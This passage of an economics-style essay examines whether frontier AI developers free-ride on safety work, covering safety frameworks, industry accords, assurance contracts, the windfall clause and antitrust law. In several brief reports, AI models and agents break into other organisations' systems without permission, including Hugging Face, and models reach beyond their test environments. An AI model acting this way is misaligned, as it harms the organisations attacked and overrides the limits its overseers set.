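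Donors also pay for much of the monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepts no payment from developers for its work, although they give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, grades companies on safety. Four of the nine companies in its July 2026 index, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer its survey (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

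This looks like second-order free-riding, since companies seeking valuations of more than a trillion dollars leave charities to pay for checking on them. But a developer that wanted to pay its share couldn't just give METR money, because METR would lose some of its credibility by accepting it. The nuclear industry avoided this problem by charging every utility a fee.

### Work that companies have given away

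AI developers contribute some work that their competitors can use, so they are not simple free riders. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. By comparison, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. Anyone who uses the libraries benefits, including Anthropic's competitors. The project also advertised Claude to people who buy software tools, so it probably had a private return as well.

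OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, with guidelines for the evidence a developer should gather before continuing a large training run. A competitor can copy the guidelines for free, although following them will take time. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic has made similar plans.

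Developers have also reported embarrassing incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI said models had reached beyond their test environments. A company has good reason to hide such incidents, because the warning mainly helps others. But a break-in at another organisation is harder to hide, because that organisation may reveal it. Reports of near misses that nobody outside the company could have noticed would be better evidence of generosity.

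This is consistent with the theory of public goods, which predicts that those with the most at stake will spend something, but too little. To measure how far AI developers fall short, one would need to know what each would spend if it received the full benefit of its spending.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Developers have been more open about competition in their written safety policies. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) removed this requirement in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. The company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it had not made sense to make "unilateral commitments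 if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety efforts instead of keeping to a safety standard alone. The critical blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarised this change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if another company has done so first.

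Other developers had reserved some freedom of this kind earlier:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warns that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
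- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 doesn't need such a clause. It reserves its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model could take Meta's own model out of that category.

OpenAI's clause may not last in this form, because the company was revising the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An upcoming model, Astra, had come close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. A threshold barely constrains a company whose models are far below it, so a written promise is first really tested when a model gets close. According to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold.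 The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own account of its policy supports their finding.

A developer with a matching clause like these does less when its competitors do less. That makes it more like the conditional cooperators among the students in Zurich than a pure free rider, which would do less when its competitors do more. The clause can also make sense under the weakest-link rule, because refusing to explain how to make a biological weapon protects the world much less once a competitor's model will explain it.

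Matching can still lower safety across all developers. If three developers each promise to do as much as the others, they can keep that promise at a high level of safety or a very low one, and if one cuts its safeguards, the other two are allowed to do the same. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer that cut first would slow such a decline but not prevent it, because that developer could cut its safeguards again.

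In a passage collected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon's safety framework commits the company to funding academic research on alignment and publishing its own findings "while borrowing learnings presented by other academic institutions". Research is published for others to use, so borrowing it is free-riding only when a company pays for less research than it would if there were nothing to borrow.

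### The letter, the call and two agreements

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories wanted a way to slow everyone down, and did not ask their own employers to slow down alone. People would ask for this if they thought they were in a race that no company could leave by itself.

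In his essay of 12 September, Amodei similarly urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios later recalled in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Less than two months after the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI's help with the research.

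Critics can fairly call this inconsistent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models, and a company can do that without the others' agreement. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can sincerely want a joint halt and still have reason to keep building until there is one.

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino reports, they were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

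- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

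The accord imposes no penalties or new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

It is doubtful that the accord adds much, because the signatories had already introduced several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Gan did not expect the accord to slow the race because it places no limit on speed. The audit reports go to each company's own board, so competitors would not necessarily learn from faults that auditors found.

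The signatories' most useful promise may be to meet regularly and agree on standards. A common standard can be a coordination good in Barrett's scheme, so signatories could keep using a shared format for incident reports even without penalties. An agreement to test each model for six more weeks would probably need penalties, because the first company to break it would gain six weeks on the others.

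The American government has also begun to pay for some preparation. A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. It also put the official Emil Michael in charge of setting up an incident reporting system, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If the system works and its reports reach every developer, taxpayers will have paid for a public good that companies had little reason to organise themselves.

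Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

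If the signatories publish their warnings, Google and Meta will receive them without having promised any in return. That would be small-scale free-riding, although both companies had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier and might publish warnings anyway. They may also have stayed out because their own government did. If the signatories share warnings only among themselves, the warnings will be a club good, and non-signatories will have a reason to join.

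### Telling free-riding apart from other motives

Spending on safety is low compared with spending on capabilities, and several companies have weakened their promises. Both facts fit free-riding, but they fit just as well if companies are racing, do not believe in the danger, keep their safety work secret, or expect later AI to do that work. A researcher would need to see how a developer's behaviour changes with its circumstances to tell these explanations apart.

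| Explanation | Behaviour that would support it | What is known up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | The developer cuts its own work on a problem after a competitor publishes a solution, and resumes if the competitor stops | No published study seems to have tested this |
| Racing | It shortens safety work when a competitor is close to a launch, and does more when everyone has to wait | Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competition as a reason not to hold back alone |
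| Disbelief | It does more after strong new evidence of danger, whatever competitors do | OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems |
| Secrecy | Inspectors find much more safety work than it has published | Inspectors have begun work, but nobody has published such a comparison |
| Deferral | It reserves money or computing power now for safety research by later AI | OpenAI expects automated research to help with alignment |

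Free-riding is hard to test for. Suppose one developer publishes a monitoring tool in September and another cuts its monitoring team in October. The second may be free-riding, or it may have been short of money. It may also have moved the team to an unsolved problem, sensibly avoiding duplicate work as SEMATECH's members appear to have done. Distinguishing these explanations would require following what the staff did next in many such cases.

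A competitor's publication can also lead a developer to do more. Finke mentions critics who consider some of OpenAI's safety work derivative of Anthropic's. If they are right, OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's ideas and then spent its own money on similar projects. That is closer to the encouragement effect in Bolton and Harris's model than to free-riding.

News that affects every developer at once can also make them seem to be responding to each other. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If all the developers increased their monitoring afterwards, each might have been responding only to the break-in. A better test would use publications whose timing had nothing to do with the danger, such as papers that a company's lawyers had delayed for several months.

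The public data are too sparse to show whether a developer does less safety work when a competitor publishes its own. Finke found 59 OpenAI posts over ten years, or about six a year. If two of those six were about safety and a competitor's publication caused OpenAI to halve its safety effort, the visible effect would be one fewer post that year.

Internal records would be far more useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they have, how they distribute computing power, and whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capability research. It also suggests that governments collect some of these figures confidentially and perhaps publish them as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide free-riding. If one developer raised its safety spending by $50 million and another cut its own by the same amount in response,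 the total would not change.

#### What the companies' own statements suggest

There is more direct evidence for racing, because companies admit to it. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and says its own recent pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. When Anthropic published its measurements, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, a prediction that could be checked if they ever did. But competition is also a convenient excuse, because it is easier for a company to tell the public that it would do more if its rivals did than to admit it hoped they would do the work for it.

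Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. This was close to a natural experiment in how a developer responds when a competitor pauses. METR was studying Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, so it was well placed to see whether Anthropic sped up, slowed down or ignored the pause. Its published assessment instead examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic may also have had a good reason to continue, since the incident that worried OpenAI had involved OpenAI's models.

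Disbelief in the risks is a poor explanation for some companies' conduct but a plausible one for others'. According to Basu, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The leaders may have doubted the warnings, or believed them but decided that acting on them would take too long.

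Companies keep some of what they do secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This can be responsible, because a developer that publishes everything it learns may speed up the race, as Blomquist and colleagues' safety-capability paradox implies. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, so Anthropic benefits from them whatever its motive.

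There is also some support for waiting. OpenAI is pursuing automated AI research partly because it "could help us solve alignment", according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. An Anthropic experiment shows why waiting might be attractive. Nine copies of Claude spent a combined 800 hours on an open-ended safety problem, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

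Results like this also make spending a less reliable measure of effort. A developer that replaced a million-dollar team with agents could report a lower safety budget while doing more research. However, the experiment used a problem with a measurable answer, and it is much harder to score work on whether a superintelligent system is deceiving its overseers. A developer could show that it was deferring such work rather than neglecting it by reserving a share of its computing power for alignment research once the automated researcher exists.

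Governments' motives are just as hard to infer. The United States' absence from the Paris Call could reflect fear of losing a race or hope that another country will pay for safety. Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which Mills quotes, suggests that the fear matters more to the current American government.

### Whether joint restraint serves the companies

Some critics suspect that the companies' calls for restraint have little to do with safety. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, observes that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost. When Anthropic released a major update to Claude, many of OpenAI's best customers switched. Each company therefore has to keep paying for a better model, and none can stop long enough to recover what it spent on the last one.

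Doctorow argues that the companies could escape this situation by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and it would leave the market to Chinese models that are only about four months behind. A government afraid of superintelligence might solve both problems by permitting the agreement and keeping Chinese models out. On this view, "pacing the frontier" is a cartel justified as a safety measure.

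The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks such theories are clearly false, partly because experts with no stake in the companies are equally worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and other researchers have given up company shares worth millions. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company.

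Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At OpenAI in 2017, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

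This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence about who would benefit from acting on them. Amodei can have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still run a company that would earn more if its competitors slowed down. In the race models, joint restraint is supposed to raise the companies' combined payoff, so a gain to the companies can't show that the danger is invented. A cartel that raises prices harms its customers, but one that prevented a catastrophe would help them. People who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore disagree about which kind of cartel joint restraint would create.

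The industry's political spending also suggests that leading companies are not united in wanting regulation to protect them. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the OpenAI co-founder Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway, according to Hashim and Irwin. That is about ten times what the Frontier Model Forum announced for its AI Safety Fund. By October 2026, however, Leading the Future had reported a quarter without new donations, and groups that favour AI safety had become major funders too.

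The terms of a proposal are better evidence of whom it serves than its proponents' motives. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would restrict the leaders most and let smaller competitors catch up, so a cartel would have little reason to want it. OpenAI could easily pay for a licence that cost every developer $50 million, but the same fee could bankrupt a start-up. Mistral, a French developer that releases its models for others to modify, raised a related concern when the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade, telling Axios that there was also a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

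## Voluntary mechanisms

A company that would contribute if others did can write that condition into a contract or a public promise. Companies can also reserve some benefits for contributors, or agree in advance to share what the winner of a race would earn. No government forces companies to join these arrangements, so joining has to be worthwhile for them.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that an organiser collects only if enough others pledge too. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. A lab that signs one can't end up paying for half a project, but it has no reason to sign if it expects the others to refuse.

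In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version of the assurance contract, called the dominant assurance contract. If too few people pledge, the organiser refunds those who did and pays each of them a bonus.

Suppose three labs each value a shared set of tests at 50, and the tests cost 90. The organiser could require 30 from each lab, or accept 45 each from any two and let the third stay out. The failure bonus is 5 either way. The table shows one lab's net gain.

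| What the other two labs do | Three pledges of 30 needed: pledge | Three pledges of 30 needed: stay out | Two pledges of 45 needed: pledge | Two pledges of 45 needed: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pledge | 20 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| One pledges | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither pledges | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When the tests require pledges from all three labs, each lab does best by pledging, whatever the others do. All three therefore pledge, the tests go ahead, and the organiser never has to pay a bonus. Without the offer of a bonus, a lab that expected another to refuse would have no reason to pledge.

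When two pledges are enough, each lab would prefer to stay out while the other two pledge, because it then gets the tests for free. A lab always gains 5 by pledging and gains 50*p*² on average by staying out, where *p* is the chance that each other lab pledges. If the labs choose at random, these two amounts must be equal, so *p* is about 0.32 and the tests go ahead only 24 per cent of the time.

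The contract that requires all three labs to sign has the same problem. If one lab refuses, the other two still gain 5 each by paying 45, so they have good reason to draw up a new contract without it. A lab that expects this will refuse to sign. Three labs whose executives know each other can renegotiate more easily than thousands of strangers on a crowdfunding site.

The organiser also has to know roughly what the project is worth to each lab. A lab that valued the tests at 25 would lose 5 if it pledged 30 and the tests went ahead, so it would pledge only if it expected another lab to refuse. If everyone knows that one lab will refuse, the other two can pledge just to collect the bonus.

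*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that refund bonuses could raise the success rate of campaigns by 50 per cent or more. Paying bonuses only to early pledgers worked as well as paying them to everyone, and cost less. But the participants weren't business rivals, and a developer might refuse to pay for tests that helped a competitor more than itself.

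### Matching funds

Assurance contracts suit projects with a fixed price. For projects where more work is always somewhat better, a funder can match contributions to lower the price of the next unit, as the philanthropist did by offering to pay 40 per cent of the first lab's costs.

Labs can also match each other's contributions. Suppose two labs each get a benefit of 6√*G* from a total of *G* units of preparation, which cost 1 each. Acting separately, they buy 9 units in total. If each promises to add one unit for every unit the other chooses to buy, a lab that spends 1 gets two units. They then buy 36 units, the efficient level, and each pays 18.

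Getting both labs to make the promise is difficult. If a lab had been providing all 9 units, the agreement would raise its net gain from 9 to 18. But a lab that had been free-riding already had a net gain of 18, so it would gain nothing from the agreement.

The best-known field test of matching, reported in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007), used letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American non-profit. Offering to match donations raised revenue per letter by 19 per cent, but offering $3 for every dollar worked no better than offering $1. Companies might respond more to the match rate than individual donors did, but they would also have more opportunity to cheat. Without a common definition of safety spending, a developer could collect matching money by relabelling work it was already doing.

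### Promises to act if rivals act

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if specified others also act. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Existing company clauses, by contrast, mostly let a developer do less on safety when its rivals do less.

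In the earlier case, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two developers, an unrestrained race 5, and exploiting a restrained rival 12. Trust alone is not enough, because a developer that trusts its rival to show restraint still gains by exploiting it. But if each promises restraint only while the other shows it, and each can immediately see what the other is doing, neither can exploit the other. Each then chooses between mutual restraint, worth 10, and a race, worth 5.

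In practice, a developer might cheat without anyone noticing. If both developers would go back to racing once cheating was discovered, a developer gains by cheating only when the chance of escaping notice is above 71 per cent. Inspections that catch about 29 per cent of cheats would therefore be enough to deter cheating. But if secretly winning the race were worth 100 instead of 12, inspectors would have to catch about 95 per cent.

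Labs that kept working in secret would also have to be caught quickly. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a lab that worked in secret for eight months could have a model that completes tasks four times as long.

Anthropic says a credible pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more limited scheme, which Felstead describes. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

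Nobody has tried a verified pause of this kind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause training for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. The letter offered developers no way to check on each other, so its failure is weak evidence of how a verified agreement would work.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter doesn't explain how to judge the project's values or its chances, so OpenAI could almost always find a reason not to act. A useful promise would name the developers it depends on and an outside body to decide whether they have complied.

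### Clubs for contributors

Suppose six companies could each share a report on attempts to misuse their models. Each report costs 5 to prepare and is worth 3 to every other company. If the reports are public and the other five companies contribute, the sixth gains 15 by not contributing and 10 by contributing. If only contributors can read the reports, a company that doesn't contribute gains nothing, so contributing becomes the better choice.

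The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to such a club. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* found very few public details of how it works. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

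The Forum has made little progress against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Evidence of distillation, such as suspicious accounts and query patterns, is scattered across many companies. But Meserole said that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

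A developer could also reward companies that contribute to shared preparation by giving them early access to a model. Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hacking. Restricting access also makes sense for security, since publishing the model would help attackers too.

Withholding safety techniques from non-members is harder to justify, because it puts the club's own members in more danger. In an earlier example, one careless developer out of three left the world with about a 78 per cent chance of escaping disaster. If the other two shared a technique that raised the careless developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 90 per cent, the world's chance would rise to about 88 per cent. A club should therefore give urgent warnings and basic safeguards to everyone, and reserve benefits such as early access or help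 from members' engineers for its members.

### Joint research

Two labs can trade safety work directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models. Each got an outside check that might find problems its own staff had missed, and either could have refused to continue if the other had done a poor job. They tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but would also reveal more to a competitor.

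Labs could also pool computing power for safety tests, or jointly build models for safety research. Such a venture would need a minimum contribution from each member, as SEMATECH did. Members would also have to agree on which findings they could use in their own products. Without such an agreement, each would have a reason to send its second-best researchers and withhold its most valuable ideas.

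### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, examines whether such a clause would also make an AI race safer.

They add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where *e* measures how bad a rival's victory is for a team, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause adds *τ*, the share of profits that the winner donates, and *d*, which measures on the same scale how bad it is for a team when the money goes to good causes. If the leader is ahead by *Δ*, its level of safety is

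*s* = *Δ*(1 − *τd*) / [*e*(1 − *τ*)]

up to a maximum of 1. A larger pledge makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so the leader can take more precautions without the follower trying to overtake it.

In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2, *e* was 0.5, and the leader had to cut its safety to 0.4. Suppose both teams like the good causes fairly well, so that *d* is 0.2.

| Share of profits pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
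|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both teams gain from signing the clause, even though it requires the winner to give away most of its profits. Bova and colleagues also find that firms gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. Learning who is ahead usually doesn't give a firm a reason to withdraw.

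One exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway and would only lose money by signing. Its refusal does no harm in the model, where such a leader really is safe, but a real company might refuse because it wrongly believed it was in that position.

The clause's weakest point is enforcement, because a company that had won the race to superintelligence might have enough power to disrupt any court case against it. The clause reduces the pressure to race, but its donations would come too late to fund the preparatory research that each lab leaves to the others.

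### When one large developer stays out

Joint research can work even if a small lab free-rides. In the example of three labs with stakes of 6, 3 and 1, the efficient level of research was 100 units. If the labs with stakes of 6 and 3 decided jointly, they would buy 81 units, even though the smallest lab paid nothing. But if the largest lab stayed out, the other two would want only 16 units in total. The largest lab already buys 36 by itself, so their joint venture would add nothing.

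A large developer that stays out does more damage to a joint pause, because it gains ground while the others wait. If Chinese developers are four to six months behind and don't join, a one-year pause by American companies could give the Chinese developers the lead. Bova and colleagues' windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which protects the signatories but gives each company a veto.

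Frontier developers are best placed to cooperate on work that helps even if some of them don't take part, such as testing each other's models, sharing warnings and paying for tools with a known price. Because there are few of them, each can see whether its partners are doing their part. A promise to slow down, by contrast, needs every leading developer to join.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead's analysis suggests that these rules apply to AI safety roughly as follows.

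| Activity | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| One developer slows down by itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Joint research and testing | Usually the rule of reason |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor that can trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still resembles one |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

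The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research extra protection. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. A joint pause has a further problem, because the features that make it credible, such as inspections and penalties, also help prove that competitors made an agreement.

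Developers that agree to pause may not be able to defend the agreement against an antitrust challenge by pointing to safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competition on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a threat of catastrophe differently, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation.

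#### The case for an exemption

Just Security's article argues that this uncertainty discourages even useful conversations. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and official advice on a specific plan often takes months. New guidelines would help, but they wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

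There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that companies could legitimately share information about cyber threats. Some companies still hesitated, and Congress passed an explicit exemption the next year.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information and help each other address listed dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and AI that dangerously improves itself. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce such a risk. The government could still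 ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall danger.

The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the idea through an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, argues that these conditions make abuse very unlikely. That seems too confident. The bill would keep notices of planned delays secret from the public, so customers and smaller competitors could struggle to challenge them. Its explicit statement that it does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets covers only information sharing and assistance, not delays, although companies that delayed a model for either purpose would fail the test of exclusive purpose.

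Earlier in 2026, senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

#### Whether the exemption is a ruse

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues for structuring safety talks differently. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in detail against immunity. Teachout says that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a cartel could escape the pressure of liability, which normally deters companies from building dangerous products and investors from funding them.

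American officials are suspicious too. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has called the companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

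Teachout's argument is persuasive about research, because any developer can publish a safety technique without an exemption. A company that blames antitrust law for not publishing may prefer to keep the technique to itself. The argument is weaker for a joint pause, which requires an agreement and not just shared information. Liability may also do little to deter a disaster that would leave nobody to sue. But an exemption would only remove an obstacle to cooperation, and wouldn't give a developer that wanted to race any reason to stop.

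Antitrust guidance might be enough for less controversial cooperation. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what was allowed or review particular plans quickly. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies are already rewriting their general guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Mercatus Center, a think tank, has asked them to cover joint research and safety testing.

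Felstead thinks the cleanest solution for a pause would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

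## Compulsory mechanisms

A developer can refuse to join a club or sign an assurance contract, but it can't opt out of a law, at least in the country that passed it. Legislators can therefore hold every developer to the same rule, collect money for safety research, or make developers pay for the harm they cause.

### Rules for every frontier developer

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined the law he wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five requirements for companies at or near the frontier:

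- They would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block its release, or even its training and internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
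- A model much more capable than earlier ones could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
- Companies could not cross certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic's CEO argues for compulsion on the grounds that, however safe the other companies are, it takes only "the defection of one company to put the public at risk" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

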